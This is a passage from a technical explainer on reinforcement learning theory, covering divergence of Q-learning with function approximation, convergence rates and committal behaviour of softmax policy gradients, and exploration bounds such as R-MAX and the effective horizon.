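Step sizes that satisfy the theorem guarantee convergence with probability 1, but convergence can still be too slow to be practical. A simple example is a single state that leads back to itself with a known reward. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, halving the initial error takes more than 500 updates for γ = 0.9 and about 7 × 10²⁹ for γ = 0.99. With steps of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) at update t, one of the schedules that Li and colleagues analyse, which also satisfies the theorem, it takes 10 updates for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

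### Two states that share a parameter

The guarantee does not survive the move from a table to shared parameters. A standard two-state example shows why. The estimated value of the first state is w and that of the second is 2w. From the first state the only action leads to the second, and from there the only action ends the episode. All rewards are 0, so the correct answer is w = 0. An update in the first state gives

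w ← w + α(0 + γ · 2w − w) = w [1 + α(2γ − 1)].

For γ above 0.5 the factor is greater than 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 it is 1.08, and 100 updates take w from 1 to about 2,200. Shrinking the steps only slows the growth. With steps of 1/n, w still grows roughly as n to the power 0.8. The starting point now matters too, since w stays at 0 if it starts there and otherwise diverges to plus or minus infinity.

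The Bellman update T is still a contraction here, but fitting its result causes divergence. Moving the first state's estimate all the way to its target changes w to 1.8w, which also moves the second state's estimate from 2w to 3.6w. In a table, the second state's estimate would not have changed.

So far every update has taken place in the first state. Suppose instead that a share d of them take place in the second, where the target is 0 and each update pulls w down by 4αw. The average change in w is then

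α [(1 − d)(2γ − 1) − 4d] w

and for γ = 0.9 it becomes negative once d exceeds 1/6. An agent that simply lives through its episodes visits the second state after every visit to the first, so d is at least 1/2 and w shrinks to 0. The divergence needs data in proportions that the agent's own behaviour would not produce. It also needs bootstrapping. If the target were the observed return, which is always 0, every update would shrink w.

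### Baird's counterexample

In 1995 Leemon Baird published a larger example in which the data cover every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a star of six states. Under the policy the agent is learning about, the five outer states all lead to the inner one, but the updates sample all six states equally often, and the weights grow without bound.

The arithmetic resembles the two-state case. Baird's estimate for outer state i is w₀ + 2wᵢ, and his estimate for the inner state, which leads back to itself, is 2w₀ + w₆. All rewards are 0, so the approximation can represent the correct values exactly by setting every weight to 0. Suppose w₀ is 1, the other weights are 0, and γ = 0.99. The outer estimates are 1 and their targets are 1.98, so each is too low by 0.98. The inner estimate is 2 and its target is also 1.98, so it is too high by 0.02. One update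 in each state raises w₀ five times and lowers it once, for a net change of +4.86α. An agent that followed the policy would instead spend nearly all its time in the inner state, where the small downward corrections happen.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, later named the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation the "deadly triad". The *Survey* goes too far in saying that any two of the three are safe together, since *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points to an example in which on-policy training also diverges. The *Survey* contrasts Baird's example with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that bootstrapped with a neural network but learned from its own games. Baird's remedy was gradient descent on the squared gap between estimates and targets, which converges, though generally to a different answer.

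### What newer theorems recover

Several results from 2025 and 2026 rule out divergence under stated conditions. Liu and colleagues study linear Q-learning with its standard update, where each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. Building on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn, they show that the average squared size of the weights falls to within a constant bound and stays there. The agent must mostly choose actions that its current estimates favour, choose a small share at random, and follow a rule that keeps its preference from sharpening as the weights grow. Random actions must also be able to take the agent from any state to any other. This does not contradict Baird's result, because Baird fixed the sampling in advance, while here the data follow the policy as it changes.

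Bounded weights are a modest guarantee, since the weights can keep changing within the bound and the resulting policy can be poor. Liu and colleagues cite a reason not to expect much more. Finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even when the optimal Q-values are exactly linear in the given features, so a fast method for all such problems is very unlikely. They also ran their version on a seven-state form of Baird's example, and the weights stayed bounded for 1,500 steps. This was a mild test, though, because as they describe the set-up, every action leads to the inner state, so a run would hardly ever update the outer states that cause the divergence.

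Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give a condition for convergence. Each policy the agent might switch to has a matrix that describes how an average update changes the error. If every sequence of these matrices shrinks the error at some minimum rate, the average updates converge to a single solution. In the two-state example, the matrix is the number 1 + α(2γ − 1). Checking the condition requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have. The theory for sampled updates also assumes independent samples in which every state-action pair can occur. Even then, the limit is a set of weights consistent with its own targets, and the values those weights produce need not be close to optimal.

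Engineers often stabilise training with a target network, a frozen copy of the parameters that supplies the targets until the next refresh. One of Lee and Lim's examples shows that a target network alone does not guarantee stability. Two states have features 1 and −10, and 99% of updates fall on the first. Ordinary updates with α = 0.1 reach the right answer in one step of the averaged update. Fitting the frozen targets completely before each refresh multiplies the parameter by about −4 every time, so it diverges. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), adding truncation, which cuts off estimates outside a fixed range, makes the linear case provably stable. The number of samples needed to reach error ε then grows as 1/ε², up to an error that the features impose.

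Another approach restricts the approximation so that it cannot magnify errors. In *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, Wang (2026) requires that neither fitting the parameters nor turning them back into Q-values increases the largest difference between two tables. Weighted averages satisfy this requirement, unlike the estimate 2w. The whole procedure is then still a contraction, and the error falls roughly as 1/√n after n steps of a single run, down to a limit set by the representation. The theorem covers a neural network if training adjusts only its output layer and the layers meet the same restriction.

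When every layer of the network learns, the assumptions become harder to check. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 theorem for deep Q-networks, which combine Q-learning with a neural network, a target network and a buffer of stored experience. The error falls as 1/√N, where N is the buffer size, but the theorem assumes the network can represent the true Q-values exactly, which nobody can verify without knowing those values. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a bound for a variant of Q-learning that uses fixed features and is designed to withstand errors in the transition probabilities. The data required grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. Extending the proof to learned features remains an open problem.

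### Irreversible actions

Designers of an agent for the open world, such as a household robot or a program with access to real accounts, can easily meet some of the table theorem's conditions by capping the rewards and choosing the step sizes. But an agent that weights its millionth visit by one millionth barely reacts when the environment changes, as open environments do when people move the furniture or other agents adapt. A finite table won't work because the agent hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice, and the agent also seldom observes everything that matters.

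Singh and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other. Without that assumption, the condition on visits can fail permanently. Add a third action to cell 1 of the corridor, a jump into a pit with no way out and no reward, and let the agent return to cell 1 after each coin. Suppose it explores with probability 0.5/n on its nth visit to cell 1, choosing evenly among the three actions, and that its estimates never favour jumping. It has about a 9% chance of staying out of the pit for a million visits, and if it continues forever, it falls in with probability 1. After that, no entry outside the pit is updated again, so the theorem no longer applies to those entries.

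If an agent refuses to jump, its entry for the jump keeps its initial value forever, so the starting table matters after all. If that value is 0, it happens to be correct. But a second corridor could be identical except that the jump lands on a coin worth 100. An agent that never jumps can't tell the two corridors apart and does badly in the second, while an agent that jumps to find out can't continue in the first. No learning rule does well in both without outside information, so a better algorithm can't replace the condition that Watkins and Dayan imposed.

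Resets remove the difficulty in simulation. If the agent falls into a pit, only that episode ends and the designers start another, which the theorem permits because steps need not be consecutive. Nobody can reset a patient harmed by a drug or restore a deleted file that had no copy. SARSA's caution near hazards helps only after the agent has experienced the losses recorded in its table.

Such an agent has to learn about some actions without trying them, for instance by generalising from smaller falls. That requires shared parameters, and the theorems for shared parameters also have conditions on which states and actions the agent visits. Liu and colleagues assume that random play can reach every state from every other, and Lee and Lim assume that every state-action pair keeps appearing in the data. A pit with no exit violates both conditions. Wang assumes that a long run settles into a stable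 pattern of visits. An agent stuck in the pit can satisfy this assumption while visiting only the pit.

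## Policy gradient from a uniform start: convergence and its speed

According to *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021), researchers long assumed that policy-gradient methods could not be guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, because expected return is not a concave function of the policy's parameters.

A function is concave if its value halfway between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. A concave function has no local maximum below its global maximum, and its slope flattens out only near the top. The expected return of a softmax policy is not concave, even with just two actions worth 1 and 0. The return is then the probability of the better action, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the better action's score minus the other's. At x = −4 the return is 0.018 and at x = 0 it is 0.5, which average 0.259, but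 halfway between, at x = −2, it is 0.119. The curve is S-shaped and nearly flat at the bottom as well as at the top, so a policy that almost always picks the wrong action gets almost no gradient.

Still, for a single choice, the gradient is zero only if every action earns the same reward, because its component for action a is π(a)[r(a) − J] and a softmax policy with finite scores gives every action a positive probability. The scores could also diverge, with the policy approaching one that always takes an inferior action. Alekh Agarwal and colleagues excluded this possibility in work that first appeared in 2019, by proving that exact policy gradient on a softmax table converges to an optimal policy, provided that training episodes can begin in any state. Their theorem did not give a rate of convergence.

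### From a gradient inequality to a rate

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* supplied one. The argument for a single choice among K actions is short. Let a* be the best action, and let δ = r(a*) − J be the gap between its reward and the policy's expected reward. A vector is at least as long as any one of its components, so

‖∇J‖ ≥ π(a*) δ.

The gradient can therefore be small only if the policy is nearly optimal or the best action is very unlikely. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, each exact step raises J by at least ‖∇J‖²/5. If the best action's probability never drops below some number c, each step then shrinks δ by at least c²δ²/5, so 1/δ grows by at least c²/5. After t steps,

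δ ≤ 5 / (c² t).

Everything specific to the starting point is in c, the smallest probability the best action ever has during training. From a uniform start, that is 1/K. All the scores begin equal, and the best action has the largest advantage, so its score rises most on the first step. From then on it has both the highest probability and the largest advantage, so it keeps its lead and its probability keeps growing. The bound becomes

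δ ≤ 5K² / t,

which for three actions guarantees a gap below 0.01 after 4,500 steps, and for a hundred actions after 5 million.

A sharper analysis cannot improve the 1/t rate, because the updates shrink as the policy improves. Suppose there are two actions and the worse one has a small probability q. The change in the scores is proportional to q, so each halving of q takes about twice as long as the one before. With a step size of 2/5, the gap to the best reward is eventually close to 1.25/t, whatever the two rewards are. The paper proves a general lower bound of Δ²/(6t) for large t, where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. With three actions and Δ = 0.1, this is about 27,000 times smaller than the upper bound, so the bounds only loosely constrain the constant.

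### Two starts that look alike

The same paper shows how c can affect the speed of convergence, using three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. One run starts with probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94) and another with (0.01, 0.05, 0.94). Both almost always take the worst action at first, and they differ only in which of the two better actions is rarer. The first run is close to the optimal policy after 100 steps, but the second takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action.

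The expected reward starts at about 0.15 in both runs, so both good actions are far above average and their scores rise. The rate of increase is proportional to the action's probability, and in the second run the second-best action's score initially rises 4.4 times as fast as the best action's. The second-best action soon takes most of the probability, J approaches 0.9, and the best action's advantage shrinks to about 0.1.

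At that point the best action's score still rises more slowly than the second-best action's, because of the worst action. The best action's score rises at a rate of about 0.1π(1). The worst action's remaining probability keeps the average reward below 0.9, so the second-best action still counts as better than average. Its score rises at a rate of about 0.8π(3) − 0.1π(1), which its own probability barely reduces because it is close to 1. The best action's score rises faster only once π(1) is more than four times π(3).

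Working through the update shows that, as the worst action's probability falls sharply, the best action's probability first rises from 0.01 to about 0.03. It then falls to about 0.004 before recovering. The bound 5/(c²t) is then about 350,000/t, compared with 2,000/t for the other start and 45/t for a uniform one. The bound ranks the three starts correctly, but it is pessimistic, since it guarantees a gap below 0.1 from this start only after about 3.5 million steps.

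### Several states

The 1/t rate also holds for tables with many states, where c is now the smallest probability of the best action in any state at any time. The bound also grows with the number of states and with the sixth power of the discount horizon, which is a million for γ = 0.9. It assumes, as Agarwal and colleagues did, that training episodes can begin in every state. The corridor with a coin does not meet this condition because all its episodes begin in cell 1. Some such condition is necessary in general, since a state that the agent never visits gets no updates. It was an open question whether such a condition is necessary when the agent can get from any state to any other.

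If corridor episodes begin in random cells, starting from a uniform policy works as well as it does for a single choice. Whatever the policy does elsewhere, a cell nearer the coin is worth more, so going right always has a positive advantage and its probability never falls below 1/2.

In other environments, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, and the best action can look bad until the rest of the policy has improved. A uniform policy may then turn into a poor start by itself. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* builds an environment in which this happens over and over. Gradients are exact, the initial policy is uniform, episodes begin in every state equally often, and no state has more than three actions. For γ above 0.96, a sufficiently large number of states S, and a step size α below (1 − γ)²/5, the average gap stays above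 0.07 for at least

(c₁/α) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The exponent of S is itself exponential in the discount horizon, so doubling the horizon squares the exponent.

The core of the environment is a chain of states. In each one, the agent can quit and collect about 0.5, or pass to earlier states for no immediate reward. Passing is the best choice because an agent that always acts well collects nearly 1 at the end of the chain. But the untrained agent is equally likely to choose a reward near +1 or one near −1 there, which average about zero. Passing is therefore the worst choice at first, and training correctly makes it less likely. Passing becomes better than quitting only after the agent has learned to act well in the earlier states. By then the probability of passing is tiny, and the recovery takes a time inversely proportional to that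 probability.

The third action slows learning further. It gives an immediate reward of about 0.5 and has a small chance of leading to the state two places earlier. When the policy at that earlier state improves, this action becomes slightly better than quitting. It is also much more probable than passing, so it becomes dominant first, as the second-best action did in the three-action example. As a result, if one state needs T updates, the state two places further along needs roughly T to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if a state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places further along take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

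Learning is slow in the first states because the environment contains very many copies of them, and the agent rarely visits each one. This is why the bound depends on the number of states. The constants in the proof require more than 10³⁸ states, and the chain is shorter than a fifth of the discount horizon. The theorem describes how the worst case scales and is not evidence that a problem of ordinary size will be this slow, though the three-action example does show the same mechanism on a small scale.

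Natural policy gradient escapes the trap when gradients are exact. Its update leaves out the factors for π(a) and for how often the policy visits the state, so an action's score grows at a rate set by its advantage, however rare the action has become. With a step size of 2/5, each step multiplies the odds of the best action against the second-best by e^0.04. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the best action becomes more likely than the second-best after 41 steps, while the ordinary gradient needs thousands. Agarwal and colleagues show that reaching a gap of ε takes at most on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. For a single choice, Mei and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks exponentially.

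### When the agent sees only what it draws

The ranking reverses when gradients are sampled. Mei and colleagues compare three methods on a single choice with positive, noiseless rewards and no baseline: the ordinary softmax gradient, the natural gradient, and a normalised gradient, which divides each update by its length so that all steps are equally long. The last two converge exponentially fast when gradients are exact. But when the agent draws one action at a time, both have a positive probability of ending up committed to any action, including the worst. The ordinary gradient still converges to the best action in probability: the chance that its expected reward falls short of the best by more than any fixed amount goes to zero.

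This failure can happen with just two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, equal starting probabilities and a step size of 1. Each time the agent draws an action, the sampled natural gradient raises that action's score by its reward divided by its probability. If the first draw is the worse action, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.86, then to 0.95 after a second such draw and 0.98 after a third. The chance of drawing the better action shrinks so fast that, with probability of about 0.39, the agent draws the worse action every time. This is the committal pattern that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines.

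Mei and colleagues measure this tendency with what they call the committal rate. Imagine that the agent draws the same action a at every step, and see how fast the probability of all the other actions disappears. If it shrinks as

1 − π(a) ≈ 1 / tᵏ

after t draws, the committal rate for that action is k. For the natural and normalised gradients it is infinite, because the decline is exponential. For the ordinary gradient it is exactly 1, since its update contains the factor 1 − π(a), which slows it down as the policy becomes more certain.

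A method whose committal rate exceeds 1 for some inferior action a cannot converge to the best action with probability 1. The chance of drawing a forever is the product of its probabilities at every step, and that product is positive only if the probabilities of drawing something else add up to a finite number. The sum of 1/tᵏ is finite for k above 1 and infinite for k = 1. In the two-action example, the ordinary gradient with a step size of 1 still has about 2 chances in 10,000 of drawing only the worse action for a million steps, but that chance goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

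A low committal rate is not enough by itself, since a method that never changes the policy has a committal rate of 0 and learns nothing. A method also can't be slow to commit to bad actions and quick to commit to the best one unless it can tell them apart. Mei and colleagues prove a trade-off for methods that have the same committal rate for the best action and at least one other, provided that no other history of draws would make the best action more probable than drawing it every time. Such a method can converge to the best action with probability 1, or it can have some chance of converging to a single action faster than 1/t, but not both. One way to avoid this trade-off is to use a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, like the earlier 0.95, but the designers can set it only if they already know the rewards.

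Designers can also accept some failures and keep the best of several runs. If a fast method fails in 40% of runs, five independent runs will all fail only about 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest that such failures are why practitioners using PPO and TRPO, which derive from the natural gradient, need to try several random seeds. This is plausible, but those algorithms also use baselines and limit how far each update can move the policy, and the theorem does not cover either feature.

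### Any constant step size

*Small steps no more* proves that the ordinary sampled policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size, for a single choice with bounded, possibly noisy rewards. Earlier proofs needed small or shrinking steps. The new proof is based on how often the agent draws each action over an endless run.

It begins by showing that the agent draws at least two actions infinitely often. If the agent drew only one action, i, infinitely often, the other actions' probabilities would have a finite sum over the whole run. That sum would limit how far the other actions' scores could move in total. It would also limit the score of i, because each draw of i changes its score in proportion to 1 − π(i), the combined probability of the others. With every score bounded, every action would keep at least some fixed positive probability forever, so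 the agent would draw all of them infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof must also rule out the case where two inferior actions share the endless draws and the agent draws the best action only finitely often. In that case, the lowest-reward action the agent kept drawing would eventually fall below the policy's average reward, so its score would drift down and could not grow without limit. The best action's score, after finitely many draws, could not fall without limit either. The ratio of their probabilities would stay bounded, so the agent could not draw the inferior action infinitely often and the best action only finitely often. The agent therefore keeps drawing the best action. The proof then eliminates the remaining actions in order of increasing reward, since once the lowest has faded, the next lowest falls below the average. This ordering relies on the assumption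 that no two actions have the same average reward.

Again, convergence with probability 1 does not limit how long convergence takes. In the two-action example with a step size of 100, drawing the worse action first moves the scores 90 apart and leaves the better action with a probability of about 10⁻³⁹. The theorem still applies, but no real run would last long enough for the policy to converge.

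The paper's simulations show a milder version of this. They use four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ten runs of a million steps for each step size. With step sizes of 1 and 10, every run converged. With a step size of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best action at the end, and with 1,000, three were. The large-step runs that succeeded finished with much smaller gaps than the small-step runs. The earlier theory for constant steps would have required a step size below about 0.00007 here, which is far stricter than this problem needed.

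### Keeping the policy away from certainty

The ordinary gradient is slow when the policy is nearly certain, so one remedy is to reward the policy for staying uncertain. Entropy regularisation adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, to the objective. For a single choice, the best policy under the new objective makes each action's probability proportional to e^(r(a)/τ). With this bonus, no action's probability goes to zero during training. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that exact updates approach the new objective's optimum exponentially fast for tables of any finite size.

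However, the bonus changes the optimal policy. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the agent ends up taking the best action only 73% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.973. A smaller τ reduces the loss of reward but weakens the protection. The paper also considers using the bonus first and then switching it off, which removes the dependence on the starting point. But the paper's bound on the length of the first phase grows as e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1.

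Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, extend the exponential rate to continuous states and actions. Their policies score each action with a weighted sum of fixed features, using the same weights in every state. The central step in the proof is showing that the weights stay bounded during training. The entropy term guarantees this if its penalty grows without limit as the weights grow, and whether it does depends on the features.

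Their counterexample has actions on the interval from 0 to 1 and piecewise-linear features. For one direction of the weights, the score stays at its maximum across the middle third of the interval. As the weights grow in that direction, the policy approaches a uniform distribution over that third, and its penalty never exceeds τ log 3. Trigonometric features avoid this problem because no combination of them stays at its maximum over an interval of actions. The theorem also assumes exact gradients in continuous time and requires that the features can represent every policy's Q-values, apart from a term that depends only on the state. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement will not always hold in practice.

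*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) keeps the objective but changes the update. In the three-action example, the second-best action kept gaining probability because the worst action lowered the average. The new method weights each action's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 for an action that is both rare and worse than average. In the limiting version, the update ignores all actions with negative advantages. Near a policy that almost always takes one inferior action, every remaining contribution either helps the best action or is negligible. In the tabular case, with exact updates and a unique optimal policy, Mei and Osband prove convergence to that policy at a rate of 1/t, assuming that every policy keeps visiting every state.

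They describe the time to escape from such a policy as logarithmic in the ratio between the favoured action's probability and the best action's. Their bound for the limiting version is

(4K / (Δε)) · log(π(j) / π(a*))

where j is the favoured action, Δ is how much better the best action's reward is, and ε is the initial probability of all actions other than j. The factor 1/ε matters. If the agent is 99.9999% certain of the wrong action, 1/ε is a million, so the escape can still take very long. The new update stops the worst actions from deepening the trap, but the best action still gains in proportion to its own small probability. In simulations where the difference between the top two rewards shrank from 0.5 to 0.01, the new method's escape time grew roughly in inverse proportion to the difference, while the ordinary gradient's grew faster than that.

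### From one state to a network

The results differ in the problems they cover and in whether they assume exact gradients.

| Result | Problems covered | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of at most 5K²/t from a uniform start (*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*) | One state | Exact |
| Rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the run (same paper) | Finite tables, episodes beginning in every state | Exact |
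| Exponential lower bound (*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*) | A specially built table | Exact |
| Limits on fast methods (Mei and colleagues) | One state, noiseless rewards | Sampled |
| Convergence at any constant step size (*Small steps no more*) | One state, no equal rewards | Sampled |
| Exponential rate with an entropy bonus (Chen and colleagues) | Continuous states and actions, fixed features | Exact |
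| Convergence with weighted contributions (Mei and Osband) | One state and finite tables | Exact |

A single choice is a special case of a decision process, so a method that can lock onto a bad action when making a single choice has no general guarantee for decision processes. Convergence for a single choice, however, does not imply convergence when the value of one decision depends on others that are still changing. *Small steps no more* says that its result does not immediately extend to that case.

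None of these theorems covers a neural network in which all the layers learn. Mei and Osband give an example of what can go wrong when states share parameters. There are two equally likely states, and a single parameter sets the probability p of the same action in both. The action earns 10 in one state and loses 100 in the other, while the alternative earns 0 in both. The best available policy has p = 0, and the ordinary policy gradient converges to it. The limiting version of their method converges to p = 1/11 and loses about 4 per episode on average, because it ignores the episodes that lose 100, where the action has a negative advantage.

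Their experiment with a real network gave better results. They first trained a small network to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten digit, for anywhere from 1 to 10,000 steps. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to classify the images correctly, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. After 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the error rate with the ordinary gradient was higher the longer the initial training had lasted. With the new method, the error rate hardly depended on the length of the initial training.

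## Whether random exploration finds the reward

The convergence theorems for sampled policy gradients cover tasks with a single choice, where one lucky draw can reveal the best reward. In a longer task, an agent may have to get many choices right in a row before it receives any reward. Until then every return is 0, so a REINFORCE update changes nothing and a Q-table that starts at 0 stays at 0. How long this takes depends heavily on the environment.

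### Two corridors of the same length

In a corridor of 21 cells, an agent starts at the left end, 20 moves from the coin, and goes left or right with equal probability at each step. Getting from cell 1 to cell 2 takes 2 steps on average, because half its moves from cell 1 hit the wall and leave it there. Getting from cell 2 to cell 3 takes 4, because half its moves from cell 2 lead back to cell 1, and each later cell takes 2 steps more than the one before it. The expected time to reach the coin is therefore 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420 steps.

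Now suppose that any left move sends the agent all the way back to cell 1. It then needs 20 right moves in a row. Let Eₙ be the expected number of steps until it has made n in a row. After a run of n − 1, the next move fails half the time and the agent starts again, so

Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2

and E₂₀ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 steps. Ten more cells would raise the expected time to 930 steps in the ordinary corridor and to about 2.1 billion in the corridor with the reset.

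Both corridors have the same optimal policy and the same shortest route length. In both, random play also meets the Q-learning theorem's condition that every state-action pair be visited infinitely often, but this condition does not limit how long the agent takes to reach a given pair.

With the reset, reaching the first coin takes about half of the total learning time. If the agent keeps playing at random while Q-learning fills in its table, each pass carries the value back by one cell, so later passes need shorter runs of moves to the right. The table favours going right in every cell after about 4.2 million steps. Learning would take far longer if the agent acted on the table too early. If the table starts at zero and the agent breaks ties by going left and moves at random only 10% of the time, it goes right with probability 0.05 and would need about 10²⁶ steps to reach the coin once.

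### The worst case, and exploring on purpose

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves how long the search can take in a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same results. The measure is the number of steps an algorithm needs for an even chance of returning an optimal policy. With A actions and T steps per episode, there are A^T possible action sequences, and trying them in random order takes at most about A^T/2 episodes to reach that chance. For any algorithm, some environment requires almost as many.

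The proof uses a tree-shaped environment in which every sequence of actions leads to its own final state, and only one final state gives a reward. A failed episode rules out one sequence and gives no information about the others. With 2 actions and 20 steps, the search takes about half a million episodes. With 18 actions, as in some Atari games, and the same number of steps, it takes about 6 × 10²⁴.

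Most environments have far fewer states than action sequences, and an agent that explores deliberately can exploit this. The R-MAX algorithm treats every action it has not yet tried in a state as if it earned the highest possible reward, and plans accordingly. In a deterministic environment, each episode then either tries an action for the first time in some state or is already optimal. The agent therefore needs at most S × A × T steps before it acts optimally, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps per episode. For the corridor with the reset and episodes of 20 steps, this limit is 840 steps, whereas random play would need about 21 million.

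If transitions are random, one trial of an action is not enough to learn its effects. The agent can add a confidence bonus to each estimated value, which shrinks as the agent gathers data about that action. The amount of exploration needed is still polynomial in the number of states and actions.

This is a large improvement over A^T, but S may still be many millions, and an agent that uses a neural network has to judge what counts as new in situations it has never met exactly. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) reports that the known methods with strong guarantees in this setting require either solving a difficult optimisation problem or sampling from a complicated distribution. Practitioners mostly add random noise to the agent's actions instead, which works far more often than the worst case would suggest.

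### Environments that random play covers well

One explanation is that in some environments, random actions reach almost every state. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, study Q-learning that collects all its data by acting randomly before it uses the values it has learned to choose actions. The amount of data it needs depends on the covering length, the number of steps needed for a 50% chance of having tried every action in every state. Their bound on the covering length is large if random actions visit some state very rarely in the long run, or if a bottleneck separates parts of the environment.

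States cannot be exponentially rare if actions are locally symmetric, meaning that for any two states, each action that leads from one to the other has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. The ordinary corridor and most grid worlds have this property. A random walker in the ordinary corridor would spend 1/21 of its time in the last cell if the coin did not end the episode, but only about a millionth with the reset.

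Liu and Brunskill use a chain with the same reset rule to explain why the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* was so hard for agents that explore at random. The player must get through several rooms full of traps, and dying sends the player back to the start. They argue that *Pong*, which such agents learned easily, is roughly symmetric, since the player can return the ball at any angle. The argument leaves out the ball's speed and the edges of the field, so it is more of an analogy than a proof.

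Dann and colleagues also take the rewards into account. An agent with a poor policy π doesn't have to find the optimal policy at once, only some better policy π′ that its random deviations reach often enough. For tables, they define the myopic exploration gap as

α = max [J(π′) − J(π)] / √c

where the maximum is over policies π′ and numbers c ≥ 1. Neither π nor π′ may visit any state-action pair more than c times as often as the exploring agent does. The number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies grows at most as 1/α², multiplied by factors for the episode length and the complexity of the value estimates. A nearly matching lower bound shows that this dependence on α is unavoidable for agents that mix greedy and uniformly random actions.

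The paper's example is a grid world where the agent has just enough time, 13 steps, to reach a goal. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, 1/α² can be as large as 4(A/ε)¹³, where A is the number of actions and ε is the share of actions taken at random. With four actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10²¹. If the agent also gets a small reward of 1/26 every three steps along the route, 1/α² is at most about 43 million. But if the small rewards lead to the wrong corner, the agent learns to collect them all, and the goal is then as hard to find as it was without them.

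### Good moves that random play can reveal

A random player can learn which action is better without visiting every state. Laidlaw and colleagues checked whether this held in 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen, a collection of generated game levels, and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. For each environment they built a complete table of states, transitions and rewards, some with tens of millions of states, so they could calculate the optimal policy exactly.

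They also calculated the Q-values of the uniform random policy. Always taking the action with the highest of these values was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds. They then trained PPO in each environment for five million steps.

| Is acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

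PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments with the property and in 29% of those without it.

The values only have to rank the best action first, which makes the result less surprising. A random player in the corridor does badly, but going right still has the higher value in every cell. The ranking fails when a move is good only if skilled play follows it. For instance, in the chain of states that makes softmax policy gradient exponentially slow, passing looks worse than quitting until the agent has learned what to do afterwards.

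If the best action in each state also has the highest expected return when all later actions are chosen uniformly at random, the first exact policy-gradient update from a uniform policy makes that action the most likely one in every state the agent visits.

A correct ranking doesn't help if the agent can't detect it, though. In the corridor with the reset and 20-step episodes, an agent that goes right in cell 1 and then plays at random finds the coin in one of every 524,288 episodes on average. If it goes left first, it never finds the coin. Going right therefore has the higher value, but the agent typically needs hundreds of thousands of episodes to see any difference.

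### GORP and the effective horizon

To measure both requirements together, Laidlaw and colleagues introduce a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, a lookahead of k steps and a number of episodes m, and works as follows:

1. For every possible sequence of k actions, play m episodes that begin with that sequence and continue at random.
2. Average the returns for each sequence, and find the sequence with the highest average.
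3. Keep only the first action of that sequence, as the permanent choice for step 1 of the episode.
4. Repeat the procedure for step 2, starting each episode with the action already chosen, and continue until step T.

Each of the T rounds tries A^k sequences with m episodes of T steps, so the total cost is T²A^k m steps. Let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP an even chance of finding an optimal policy with lookahead k. If no m is enough, m_k is infinite. The effective horizon is

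H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

and GORP's cost with the best settings is T²A^H. The effective horizon thus replaces the full episode length in the exponent.

In the corridor with the reset and 20-step episodes, H is about 19, so GORP gains almost nothing over trying every sequence. Suppose instead that the agent gets a reward of 1 for each right move before its first left move. One episode for each action is then enough to show which is better, because going right yields at least 1 more. So H is 1, and GORP needs 800 steps. Giving all the reward at the end of the episode would make no difference, since GORP compares total returns. The search is long when nearly correct sequences get no reward, but delaying the reward need not lengthen it.

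Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of *Freeway*, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. With three actions, this gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

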